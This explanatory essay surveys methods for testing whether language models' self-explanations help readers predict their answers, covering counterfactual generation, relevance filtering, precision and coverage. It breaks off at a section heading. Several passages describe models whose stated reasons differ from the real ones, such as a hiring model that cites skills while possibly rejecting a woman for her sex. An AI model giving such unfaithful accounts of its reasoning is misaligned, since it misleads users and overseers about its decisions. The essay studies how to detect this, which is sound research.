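# Generating Relevant Counterfactual Inputs for Testing Language Models' Self-Explanations

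## What is a counterfactual test set, and why test an explanation with one?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain their own answers. A model may write out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought) or justify its answer afterwards (a post-hoc explanation). Both kinds of self-explanation usually read well, but it is harder to establish whether they inform a reader about the model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?* that researchers seldom know what really made a model behave as it did, which leaves them nothing to compare its explanation with.

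One way to test a model's explanation is to use it to make predictions. If the explanation conveys how the model decides, someone who has read it should be better at guessing the model's answers to other, related inputs. These inputs are called counterfactuals, and all the counterfactuals used to test one explanation form its counterfactual set. The result of the test depends on which inputs are chosen for the set.

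### The procedure on one example

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4, "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that Casablanca is in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon, which is pork. The facts are right and the conclusion follows from them.

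A second question is "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" Pork belly is pork, so a reader who relies on the explanation predicts "yes". When the experimenters asked GPT-4, it answered "no". The explanation led the reader to a false prediction, so it scores a miss on this counterfactual.

Here, GPT-4 is the explained model, the simulator is whoever makes the prediction, and the generator is whatever produces the new question. Chen and colleagues used language models as the generator, prompting them with each explanation to produce ten counterfactuals. A relevance filter then removed any counterfactual that was not simulatable, meaning that the explanation and common knowledge together implied no answer to it. The filter would remove a question about apple juice in Casablanca, for example. The simulators for this dataset, a collection of yes/no questions called StrategyQA, were crowdworkers.

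A miss could mean that GPT-4 doesn't apply the principle in its explanation, or that it applies the principle but also relies on an odd assumption about pork belly. Chen and colleagues told their simulators to use ordinary human knowledge for anything the explanation didn't cover, so both cases count as misses. That seems right if the purpose is to help human readers, since they end up with a wrong idea of GPT-4 either way.

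Asking people whether an explanation is good is a poor substitute for testing it. Chen and colleagues had annotators rate explanations for factual correctness and coherence, and compared the ratings with how well each explanation supported prediction. The correlation was 0.012. Noise in the ratings cannot account for this result, because the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at 0.388.

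### Why the original question cannot serve as the test

The test asks about pork belly rather than the BLT because GPT-4's explanation already reveals its answer to the BLT question. The explanation concludes that a traditional BLT might be hard to find, so any reader would predict "yes" without learning anything about GPT-4.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this leakage, meaning that the explanation gives away the output. By their estimate, explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time in CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% of the time in e-SNLI, where the task is to judge the logical relation between two sentences. Leakage makes the simulator's raw accuracy nearly useless as a measure of an explanation's quality, though they do not think it makes the explanation itself bad.

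Their own remedy kept the original input and adjusted the score. They had a simulator guess the output from the explanation alone, and counted the explanation as leaking if the guess was right. They then measured how much explanations improved prediction in leaking and non-leaking cases separately, and averaged the two effects with equal weight. On the commonsense questions, one model's explanations let the simulator predict the model's answers 92.31% of the time, compared with 90.11% for human explanations. After the adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.31 points, indistinguishable from zero, while human explanations scored 14.73.

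Experimenters can also hide the answer. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted an AI's decision from an explanation without seeing the AI's classification. This works when the explanation isn't prose that states its own conclusion. For self-explanations, changing the input works better. It is also a more useful test, because an explanation that applies only to the question already answered doesn't help the reader with the next one.

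### How the test developed

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two tasks for human subjects. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. Leakage spoils this task. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, an output and an explanation, and works out what would have to change for the model to give a different, desired output.

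Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed the second task by supplying the edits and asking people to predict the model's output on them, because getting people to invent edits does not scale well. To their knowledge, they were the first to measure counterfactual simulatability for a machine learning model. Trained undergraduates saw up to 32 inputs, each with its correct label, the model's prediction and an altered version. They predicted the model's output on the altered versions, then repeated the task on the same items with explanations. The explanations were the only difference between the two rounds, so any improvement came from them.

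Algorithms produced these explanations, for instance by listing influential words, so they were not self-explanations. The models were small classifiers of movie reviews and census records. Without explanations, participants' accuracy averaged 63.13%. Only one of the five explanation methods clearly improved it, by 9.53 points, and participants' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether they got the item right. Chen and colleagues later applied the counterfactual test to free-form explanations in natural language.

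### Another meaning of "counterfactual"

Much of the literature on explanation uses the word "counterfactual" differently. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank customer who is refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. Here the counterfactual is itself the explanation, and ideally it is the smallest change to the facts that reverses the decision.

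Language models can give such explanations of their own predictions. In an example from *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a model rates a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as high-risk for heart disease, and adds that it would have predicted low risk at 110. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also examines models that minimally edit an input to change their own prediction. Such an edit fails if the prediction stays the same.

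A test counterfactual is more like an exam question, and it need not be minimal or change the model's answer. The pork belly question was useful because the explanation implied that the answer would stay "yes". If every counterfactual in a yes/no test had to reverse the original answer, a simulator could score 100% without reading the explanation by always predicting the opposite. If none did, it could score 100% by repeating the original answer. The flip rate, the share of counterfactuals on which the explained model's answer differs from its original one, therefore has to lie between 0% and 100%. Hase and Bansal set it at one half.

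### Precision, generality and gain

Write S for the set of simulatable counterfactuals, h(x′) for the simulator's prediction on a counterfactual x′, and M(x′) for the explained model's actual answer. The first score from Chen and colleagues is the share of correct predictions:

precision = (number of x′ in S with h(x′) = M(x′)) / (number of x′ in S)

If an explanation has ten simulatable counterfactuals and eight are predicted correctly, its precision is 0.8, which is about the average found on StrategyQA.

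Their second score measures how varied those counterfactuals are:

generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs of different counterfactuals in S

The function α measures the similarity between two texts. One version, Jaccard similarity, drops common function words and divides the number of words the two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. Suppose S contains only two questions, "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" They share three words (hard, find, Casablanca) out of six, so α is 0.5 and generality is 0.5. In an illustration on Chen and colleagues' conference poster, the claim that humans do not consume meat applies to questions about Christians, Americans and kids, while the same claim about Muslims applies to a much narrower range of questions. Across the explanations they tested, generality and precision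 were essentially uncorrelated, so more general explanations did not tend to be more precise.

Precision has a gap in it. On yes/no questions a coin gets half of them right, and a simulator who knows the subject may get three quarters right with no explanation at all. A precision of 0.8 could then mean that the explanation helped a lot or hardly at all. So later studies run the simulator twice, as Hase and Bansal did, and subtract:

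simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

The room for improvement shrinks as the baseline rises. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide by the largest gain possible, which yields normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

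If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.33 and the explanations have removed a third of the simulator's errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is half as large, but its NSG is 0.5. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative value means the explanations misled the simulator.

However, NSG is unstable when the baseline is high, because it then involves dividing by a small number. A drop of ten points gives an NSG of −1 from a baseline of 0.90, but −0.33 from a baseline of 0.70. An NSG of 1 may also be impossible for any explanation to achieve, because some models answer the same question differently on different occasions. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues put the ceiling at 77.8%, compared with a measured NSG of 35.6%.

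### What the scores are averages over

Each of these scores is an average over whatever counterfactuals are in the set (for generality, over pairs of them). Suppose the BLT explanation supports correct predictions on 95% of questions about other pork dishes in Casablanca, but on only 50% of questions about pork in other Muslim-majority cities. If a generator writes nine dish questions for every city question, the explanation's precision will be about 0.91. Reversing the proportions lowers precision to about 0.55, even though the explanation and GPT-4 are unchanged.

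A filter can do the same by discarding most of one kind of question. The choice of simulator also affects the result. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave the same explanations and counterfactuals to a weaker and a stronger language model acting as simulators. For post-hoc explanations, the weaker one gained 0.315 in accuracy on average and the stronger one 0.156, largely because the stronger one already predicted well without them. A precision or NSG score therefore depends on the generator, filter and simulator as well as the explanation, and is incomplete when reported without them.

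The first limitation Chen and colleagues list is that their results depend on the distribution of counterfactuals, and they suggest that users and developers should decide which distribution they care about. Hong and Roth warn that an explanation's measured usefulness may largely be an artifact of how the experimenter constructs the counterfactuals.

### The choices a test builder makes

Published counterfactual tests differ in at least four ways: where the counterfactuals come from, how far they may lie from the original input, which of them count, and whether every explanation is tested on the same ones. For example, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a second question about the same reading passage, which is not a minimal edit of the original input.

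| Test | Source | Distance from the original | Which ones count | Same set for all explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | Edits by an algorithm | An altered copy of the input | All, with half keeping the original prediction | Yes, within each type of data |
| Chen and colleagues | Language models prompted with the explanation | No fixed limit | Those for which the explanation implies an answer | No |
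| Mayne and colleagues | Other records in the same dataset | At most two features differ | All, with a mix of true labels | Yes |
| Hong and Roth, reading passages | Other questions in the same dataset | Same passage, new question | All | Yes |

A counterfactual can be too close to the original input or too far from it. Changing a single feature cannot show whether the explanation captures how several features work together. Mayne and colleagues object that a counterfactual far from the original tests how well the simulator can guess the model's general knowledge more than how good the explanation is.

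The rule for selecting counterfactuals can change the baseline as well as the subject matter. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) kept only the machine-written counterfactuals on which the simulator and the explained model disagreed about the correct answer. This forces the simulator to rely on the explanation, but it also restricts the scores to cases where the model's behavior is surprising.

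The last choice affects comparisons most directly. When all explanations are tested on the same counterfactuals, a difference in score cannot come from one explanation getting easier counterfactuals, but some counterfactuals will be irrelevant to some of the explanations. A generator that takes each explanation as input can target what that explanation covers, but then two explanations of the same answer are tested on different counterfactuals, and the explanation that claims less may well get easier ones.

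## How does a language model write counterfactuals from an explanation?

To test the BLT explanation, someone has to think of the pork belly question. Each explanation needs several such questions, and paying people to write them all is expensive, so Chen and colleagues had a language model write them.

### The prompt

Chen and colleagues used the same prompt with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompt calls the explained model a robot and the original question the starter question. The generator receives the starter question with the robot's answer and explanation. It then has to write a follow-up yes/no question "that you can confidently guess the robot's answer to", and give its guess with reasons. The prompt includes seven worked examples to show the generator how to do the task, a technique called few-shot prompting.

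One demonstration starts from the question "Can an Asian black bear use chopsticks?" The robot answers "yes", with the explanation that Asian black bears are omnivores and omnivores can use chopsticks. The follow-up question is "Can pigs use chopsticks?" Pigs are omnivores too, so the guess is that the robot will repeat its mistake and answer "yes". The absurd premise makes this a good demonstration because the guess has to follow from the robot's claims rather than from the truth about pigs.

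Most of the other demonstrations also take a general rule from the explanation and apply it to another member of the same class. In one, the robot explains that the Palace of Westminster cannot tell time because it is a building, and the follow-up asks whether the White House can. A different kind of follow-up uses numbers from the explanation. The robot says that the ballet *Swan Lake* lasts 45 minutes and a heart bypass takes three to six hours, and the follow-up asks whether someone could watch the ballet twice before the operation ends. The expected answer is "yes", although the robot's original answer was "no".

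Only two of the seven demonstrations reverse the answer like this. If the generator copied that proportion, and the explained model answered as expected, a simulator could score 71% by always repeating the original answer.

The crowdworkers made their own predictions, and those are the ones that count, not the generator's written guess. The generator writes its guess after the follow-up question, so the guess cannot influence the choice of that question. But the guesses in the demonstrations show what kind of question supports a confident guess.

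Chen and colleagues generated ten counterfactuals for each StrategyQA explanation, and about six on average were simulatable. With six questions left after filtering, one wrong prediction lowers an explanation's precision by about 17 points. Averages over many explanations can still be reliable, but a single explanation's score is imprecise.

### Writing both sides of a comparison

The second task was harder for the generator. Stanford Human Preference is a dataset of online posts, each with two candidate replies. The model being explained picks the more helpful reply and explains its choice. For each counterfactual, the generator has to write a new post and two new replies. Chen and colleagues generated six counterfactuals per explanation, and 78.5% of them were simulatable.

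In one demonstration, the original post asks about adding blueberries to a pound cake. The robot prefers the first reply because it "provides more specific instructions". The follow-up post asks how to print a design on a T-shirt at home. The first reply recommends heat transfer vinyl and gives the steps, while the second suggests looking for videos on YouTube.

The explanation clearly implies that the robot will choose the first reply, but almost any other explanation would too, because the first reply is also longer, more detailed and more directly useful. A model that judged replies by their length would make the same choice, and its explanation about specific instructions would still be counted as predicting that choice correctly. To tell these two criteria apart, the generator would have to write a short, specific reply and a long, vague one. The prompt contains no instruction to do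 this, and the robot's choice between two such replies would be harder to guess confidently.

All three demonstrations also put the better reply in the same position as the reply the robot originally chose. If a generator followed this pattern closely, a simulator could succeed by repeating the original choice.

### Does it help to give the generator the explanation?

Chen and colleagues compared their method with Polyjuice (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021), a tool that generates variants of a sentence without using the explanation. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues built it by further training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on pairs of similar sentences. Given "It is great for kids", Polyjuice may produce "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one".

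A user can leave the choice of edit to Polyjuice or control it. Eight control codes specify the type of change, such as negating the sentence, changing a quantity, swapping phrases or deleting something. The user can also put blanks in the sentence to mark where the change should go. Some combinations of codes and blanks produce nonsense, so a filter discards any variant that is much less probable than the starting sentence under the original GPT-2.

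The diversity scores on StrategyQA are generality multiplied by 100, under three measures of similarity. The measures are Jaccard similarity; BLEU, a machine translation measure that counts shared sequences of words; and an embedding score, which compares numerical representations of the sentences' meaning.

| Measure | Polyjuice | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Both GPT models, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatable share | 55.9% | 62.7% | 56.1% | 58.7% |
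| Diversity (Jaccard) | 33.6 | 61.0 | 58.9 | 66.2 |
| Diversity (BLEU) | 43.6 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 72.9 |
| Diversity (embedding) | 15.1 | 24.6 | 25.3 | 29.6 |

These figures are from the version published in 2024. In the 2023 version, the simulatable share for GPT-3.5 is 52.7%. The 2024 figure is more plausible, because the share for the mixed set should lie between the shares for the two models.

The prompted models produced much more diverse questions than Polyjuice on all three measures, and GPT-3.5's advantage averaged 68%. But the share of simulatable questions hardly differed. It was 56.1% for GPT-4, which received the explanation and an instruction to write questions whose answers the explanation implied, and 55.9% for Polyjuice, which received neither.

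Polyjuice's questions can be relevant fairly often because it makes small edits, and an explanation of one question often covers questions that differ from it by a word or two. An edit to the BLT question might produce "Is it easy to get a BLT in Casablanca?", and the explanation implies that the answer is "no". Another edit might produce a question about getting a taxi in Casablanca, for which the explanation implies no answer. The prompted models wrote questions that differed more from one another and were still relevant at least as often.

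So the comparison does not show that reading the explanation makes a question more likely to be relevant, or that Polyjuice's relevant questions are equally useful. The question about an easy-to-find BLT counts as simulatable, but its answer is practically in the explanation, so using the question brings back much of the leakage problem that counterfactuals were supposed to avoid.

It is also unclear how much of the gain in diversity comes from the explanation. Polyjuice is a much smaller model than GPT-4, and its designers wanted its output to stay close to the input. Wu and colleagues found that T5, another language model, filled in blanks with more variety than Polyjuice but strayed further from the original sentence. The comparison between GPT-4 and Polyjuice changes the model, the instructions and the available information together. To isolate the effect of the explanation, one would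 prompt GPT-4 with and without it and compare the two sets of questions.

Chen and colleagues used the mixed set for their main results because mixing raised diversity by a further 12%. Questions from different models were evidently less alike than questions from the same model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also the models being explained, so mixing had the further advantage that neither was tested only on questions it had written.

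These figures describe language models from 2023. Current models are far more capable and would probably write more varied questions and fewer irrelevant ones. But a better model given the same prompt would still aim for questions with easily guessed answers.

### A check with explanations for the wrong answer

A test of explanations should at least give bad explanations low scores. To check whether theirs did, Chen and colleagues generated explanations they knew were bad. They took StrategyQA questions the explained model had answered correctly and made the model write a post-hoc explanation for the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% with normal explanations to 38.2% with these forced ones.

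On yes/no questions, 38.2% is worse than guessing, so the forced explanations misled the simulators. The whole procedure, from writing the questions to scoring the predictions, can therefore detect an explanation that badly misrepresents the model.

The check is less informative about subtler failures. A forced explanation supports a wrong answer, so it usually has to include a false claim or a bad inference. Suppose it states that Moroccans eat a lot of pork. The generator writes questions about other pork dishes, and the simulator predicts that they are easy to find. The explained model, no longer forced to defend a wrong answer, uses its knowledge of Morocco to answer. The prediction fails because the explanation contradicts that knowledge.

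An explanation would be more worrying if it gave true and sensible reasons that did not lead to the model's answer. The model might have answered "yes" to the BLT question because the word "hard" made that answer more likely, and then justified it with correct facts about Morocco. It would often still answer follow-up questions about pork in Morocco as the explanation predicts, because it can also recall those facts when answering them. The forced explanations do not test for this, because their flaws are more obvious.

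The gap of 45 points is also much larger than the differences people usually want to measure. In the 2024 version, Chen and colleagues added a comparison with human explanations. Annotators explained their own answers, GPT-4 wrote counterfactuals from those explanations, and the same annotators answered the new questions. Their explanations had 91.5% precision, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4's on the same examples. This 8.7-point gap is harder to interpret because the human explanations may have led to easier questions.

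### What confident guesses leave out

A generator that has to write questions whose answers can be guessed confidently will tend to write easy ones, where the explanation's rule plainly applies and nothing else interferes. An explanation is more likely to fail in borderline cases or when two considerations conflict, but the answers are also harder to guess there. The prompt therefore steers the generator away from these cases, which probably raises precision.

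An experiment by Wu and colleagues shows how different the result can be when experimenters look for surprises instead. They studied a classifier that judges whether two questions are duplicates. Thirteen graduate students saw an example, the classifier's prediction and weights estimating how much each word contributed to that prediction. The students wrote their own counterfactuals, six on average, saw the classifier's output on each, and then predicted its output on new counterfactuals.

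Some of the new counterfactuals were generated with Polyjuice and then selected because the weights were misleading. For instance, the classifier labeled "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" as duplicates. Changing "friend" to "woman" in the second question reversed the label, although "friend" had a low weight. On these counterfactuals, the students were wrong 45% of the time, barely better than chance. The selection favored failures, so this error rate is not a fair estimate of how useful the weights are in general. A set of questions whose answers people can guess confidently is biased toward successes.

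In 84% of the counterfactuals they wrote themselves, the students changed some of the most heavily weighted words in the explanation, so they learned little about the rest of the sentence. A language model that writes questions from an explanation is likely to focus on the emphasized words too.

A generator that works from an explanation can miss the counterfactuals that would expose a model's real reason, as a hiring example from Chen and colleagues illustrates. A 28-year-old Asian American woman with limited proficiency in Python and Java applies for a job as a software engineer. A model rejects her, and its explanation cites her limited proficiency, but the real cause may be that she is a woman. Given that explanation, a generator would naturally write more applicants with limited proficiency, or some with excellent skills. A man with the same skills would test whether her sex mattered.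 The explanation implies that he would be rejected too, so the relevance filter would keep him, but nothing in the explanation suggests writing him. The generator also receives the original input and could change the applicant's sex, but the prompt gives it no reason to.

The most serious omissions are the hardest to catch, because a generator working from an explanation is unlikely to vary a factor that the explanation leaves out, even if that factor decided the answer.

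It is also unclear how many of the relevant inputs the generated questions cover. Chen and colleagues defined the target loosely, as any simulatable counterfactual in natural language, and acknowledged in the 2023 version of their paper that "LLMs most likely do not cover all simulatable counterfactuals". The diversity scores only measure how much the generated questions differ from one another, and ten questions can differ a good deal while all missing the same kind of relevant input. Hong and Roth later tested explanations on StrategyQA with another kind of edit, so the dataset can be used with other ways of generating counterfactuals.

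### News summaries and medical advice

Yes/no questions make prediction simple because the simulator only has to choose between two answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to two tasks where the explained model writes a longer text. The model summarized news articles and gave advice in response to patients' questions, which came from a Taiwanese health website and were translated from Mandarin.

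Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so another model, GPT-4 Turbo, split each explanation into short, separate points. If an explanation mentions a key event and relevant quotes, a reader can expect both to appear in the summary of any article that contains them. A counterfactual counted as simulatable only if it contained every point of the explanation. Precision was the share of expected points that appeared in the explained model's output.

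GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the counterfactuals, three per explanation when human annotators did the judging and five in a larger automated run. The prompt for news was similar to the one for StrategyQA. GPT-4 Turbo had to write CNN-style articles that varied in content and whose summaries it could guess confidently. It received only the explanation, not the original article. The model being explained was instructed to keep its explanations abstract and not reveal the topic.

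This gave the generator a lot of freedom. One demonstration has an article about a woman who donated a kidney to a stranger. The explanation is to start with the subject's key decision, then cover the factors behind the event's success, its major outcomes and some statistics. The articles written from this explanation are about the eradication of a type of polio, a breakthrough in nuclear fusion and the origin of radio bursts in deep space.

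Medical explanations are tied to a particular patient, so Limpijankit and colleagues changed the instructions. The generator had to write informal online forum questions that included the symptoms in the explanation but none of the suggested treatments. If a question mentioned a saline nasal wash, the explained model might discuss it only because the patient had asked about it.

Human annotators found 74 of 76 news articles simulatable, but only 52 of 90 medical questions. Most of the failed medical questions contained between 40% and 80% of the required points, so they were on the right subject but incomplete.

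Medical explanations are difficult mainly because they list specific details, and a question that omits even one is disqualified. If an explanation contains five details and the generator includes each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five will appear in only 59% of its questions. News explanations also have several points, but these are elements that nearly any news article contains, such as a key event and when it happened.

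The prompt may have made this problem worse. In one demonstration, the explanation describes a patient who has had a constantly running nose, frequent sneezing and mucus of various colors for over three months. The first sample question written from it reads like a real patient's post, but it mentions the mucus and the dripping nose without the sneezing or the colors. The prompt therefore gave the generator an example that would fail the evaluation's strict check for every detail.

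Some failures may have come from errors in the lists of required details. According to the annotators, GPT-4 Turbo broke down 96% of the news explanations correctly, but only 57% of the medical ones. In one case it listed "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom, although the explanation had offered it as a possible cause. A counterfactual that didn't include this symptom would then fail the check, even though the explanation didn't require it. More often, GPT-4 Turbo left out a detail, which made the check easier to pass.

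Even a question with all the right symptoms can be a poor test of an explanation if it adds other details. Limpijankit and colleagues give the example of someone who sometimes has chest pain during exercise. A model might advise this person to train less intensely and warm up properly. If the person also mentions a new high-caffeine supplement, the model may advise stopping the supplement instead. A generator has to invent some background to make a question sound natural, and in medicine that background can change the advice. The explanation then appears to have failed, even though it didn't cover the new detail.

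The news articles, by contrast, were easy to make relevant, but many followed the same pattern of a headline, then the time and place, then a quote. They still received high generality scores because the similarity measure mainly reflected topic and wording, which varied more. An explanation of how a model summarizes is largely about the structure of articles, so differences in topic and wording mattered little. An opinion column or an interview would have been a harder test because it is structured differently.

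## Which counterfactuals count as relevant, and what does filtering do to the score?

A generator told to write relevant questions still writes many irrelevant ones, so someone has to sort them, and people disagree about which are relevant. Chen and colleagues describe a model that answers "no" to "Would a monkey outlive a human being on average?" and explains that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. The counterfactual is "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some annotators thought they could predict the model's answer, because the explanation shows that comparing lifespans settles such questions. Others thought they couldn't, because the explanation mentions neither turtles nor sharks.

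### The entailment rule

To reduce such disputes, Chen and colleagues framed the relevance filter as a judgment of logical entailment, meaning whether one statement follows from others. A counterfactual stays only if an answer to it follows from the original question and the model's answer and explanation, together with ordinary human knowledge. For example, a question about whether pigs can use chopsticks stays if the explanation claims that omnivores can use chopsticks, but not if it claims only that omnivores can eat meat.

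Crowdworkers applied the rule to StrategyQA in two steps. They first judged whether the explanation contained information that directly helped answer the new question, even if it didn't contain everything needed. In one example, the explanation is that Olympus Mons, a volcano on Mars, is 22 kilometers tall and would stick out of the 11-kilometer Mariana Trench. This helps answer whether the volcano would stick out of the Japan Trench, although the explanation doesn't give that trench's depth. But an explanation that citrus trees can grow in Ulaanbaatar doesn't help answer a question about palm trees there, even though the topics are similar.

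Workers who found the explanation helpful then predicted "yes" or "no". They had to accept the model's claims, even false ones, and assume that the model knew any missing fact correctly. They could look up such facts. For the Japan Trench, they would find a depth of about 8 kilometers and predict "yes". In a worked example of the first instruction, written for language models acting as simulators, the explained model has claimed that an elephant weighs about one pound, so the simulator should expect it to deny that an elephant can defeat a tiger.

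These instructions leave it unclear whether workers should exclude the turtle question. The Olympus Mons explanation gives one of the two numbers needed, while the monkey explanation gives neither, which suggests that they should. But a worker who considers the method of comparing lifespans helpful information may look up both numbers and make a prediction.

### How well do judges agree?

Workers had to answer at least nine of eleven questions correctly in a qualifying exam, and three of them judged each counterfactual. Chen and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

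kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If two judges would agree on 40% of items by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 70%.

| Pair of judges | StrategyQA | Preference task |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.486 | 0.296 |
| A person and GPT-3.5 | 0.339 | 0.058 |

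The preference task, in which the explained model picks the more helpful of two replies, was much harder to judge. The model's explanations often cite a matter of degree, such as one reply being more comprehensive, and judges can disagree about whether a new pair of replies differs enough in that respect. The kappas also combine disagreement about whether a counterfactual is relevant with disagreement about what the model will answer, so they don't measure the filter's reliability alone.

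Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 as the simulator for the preference task because it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. They kept human simulators for StrategyQA. But matching human agreement is a weak test on the preference task. GPT-4 may also predict its own choices correctly without relying on the explanation, because it would make the same choices itself.

A more concrete rule can produce more agreement. Limpijankit and colleagues had annotators look for each point of an explanation in the counterfactual and in the model's output. Their average kappa was 0.74 for medical questions and 0.54 for news. Annotators can usually agree on whether a patient mentions sneezing, but a question that leaves out the sneezing may still be relevant, because a reader might reasonably expect much the same advice for a patient who mentions only the other symptoms.

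### How much the filter discards

The filter discarded 41.3% of the StrategyQA questions in Chen and colleagues' mixed set and 21.5% of the items in the preference task. Precision averaged about 80% on StrategyQA and 89% on the preference task, but these figures cover only the counterfactuals that passed the filter. If a simulator guessed on the rest and got half right, its accuracy over all generated items would be roughly 67% and 81%.

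The losses can be far larger. In an automated run, Limpijankit and colleagues generated 250 medical questions from 50 chain-of-thought explanations by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only 55 questions passed the filter, and they came from 24 of the explanations. The precision score therefore doesn't cover the other 26, which were probably among the more detailed explanations, since those are harder to match in full.

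Coverage depends on the question generator as well as the explanation, and it seems to fall when the generator has to write more questions per explanation. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote three questions for each medical explanation, 41 of 90 were simulatable, or 46%. When it wrote ten for each, 95 of 300 were, or 32%. Coverage for news articles also fell, from 60% to 48%.

Coverage also depends on what the judge has to decide. Hong and Roth asked language models whether they could infer the explained model's answer to a follow-up question. For questions written by GPT-4, the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, answered yes 92% of the time after reading GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations and 77% of the time without any explanation. A judge can often guess an answer that the explanation doesn't imply, so this standard differs from that of Chen and colleagues. The questions also differed. Coverage figures from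 different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

### How filtering can reverse a comparison

Suppose that two explanations, A and B, each have ten counterfactuals. The numbers are invented.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatable counterfactuals | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Predicted correctly | 4 of 5 | 7 of 9 |
| Precision | 80% | 78% |
| Accuracy on all ten, guessing the rest at 50% | 65% | 75% |

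A has the higher precision, but B helps with almost twice as many questions. If the simulator has to answer all ten, B scores higher, with an expected 75% (7 correct predictions plus 0.5 correct guesses) against 65% for A (4 plus 2.5).

The result depends on how well the simulator guesses. If g is its accuracy on the discarded counterfactuals, then:

accuracy on all = coverage × precision + (1 − coverage) × g

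For A this comes to 0.4 + 0.5g, and for B to 0.7 + 0.1g, so B is ahead when g is below 0.75. A simulator who knows the subject well might exceed 0.75 without any explanation, and then A would be ahead again. Comparing A and B on all ten questions therefore requires knowing how predictable the discarded counterfactuals were.

One of Hong and Roth's edits replaces a word such as "all" with a weaker or stronger one such as "some". On these questions, counting abstentions as wrong reverses the ranking of GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, a model from Meta. When GPT-4.1 made a prediction from a model's chain-of-thought explanations, it was right 85.3% of the time for GPT-4 and 84.3% for Llama. But it made a prediction on only 66.1% of the questions for GPT-4, compared with 83.2% for Llama. Counting the abstentions as wrong gives accuracies of 56.3% for GPT-4 and 69.6% for Llama. Treating them as coin flips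 gives about 73% and 78%, so Llama still leads.

In Limpijankit and colleagues' medical results, Llama 3.3's chain-of-thought explanations scored 0.56 on precision, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4's. But only 69 of Llama's 250 counterfactuals passed the filter, compared with 103 for GPT-4. We can't score the removed cases as random guesses here, because medical advice has no 50% baseline. The precision scores show that Llama followed its explanations more closely on the counterfactuals that passed the filter, but they don't show which model's explanations would help more patients.

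Anyone who reports precision should therefore also report coverage, separately for each explained model and type of explanation. Chen and colleagues averaged their coverage figures over both models and both types, which hides any differences between the models or between the types. A report should also state how many explanations had no relevant counterfactuals left, how accurately the simulator predicted the model's answers to the discarded counterfactuals, and who judged relevance.

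However, accuracy on all generated counterfactuals shouldn't simply replace precision. The BLT explanation shouldn't get a lower score for not covering taxis in Casablanca. Counting every counterfactual is fair only if a reader of the explanation would want to predict all of them.

### The pea and the dollar bill

Even a counterfactual that passes the entailment rule may also test knowledge that isn't in the explanation. In one worked example that Chen and colleagues gave their generator, the question is whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a single pea on it. The model being tested answers "no", explaining that the bird weighs about 2 grams and a pea about 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. The expected answer is "yes", because a dollar bill also weighs about 1 gram.

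Mayne and colleagues use this question to illustrate their objection that a counterfactual can test the model's general knowledge more than its explanation. If the model estimates that a bill weighs 3 grams, it will answer "no", and that answer will still be consistent with its explanation.

Chen and colleagues anticipated the problem. They have annotators use human knowledge because finding out what the model believes about each new question would be slow and difficult. A more basic reply is that people always combine explanations with what they already know. Even the pork belly question requires knowing that pork belly is pork. A filter that rejected every counterfactual that needed an outside fact would leave little except rewordings of the original question.

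I think the objection is strongest against counterfactuals that depend on an obscure fact. Nearly everyone knows that pork belly is pork, and a language model would almost certainly get that right, but far fewer people know the weight of a dollar bill, and a model may well get it wrong. An experimenter could separate the two causes of a miss by also asking the model what a dollar bill weighs. If it answers 1 gram but still answers that the pea would not balance the scale, its explanation has failed. If it answers 3 grams, the explanation may be sound, although it still misled the reader about what the model would answer.

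### Other ways to choose what counts

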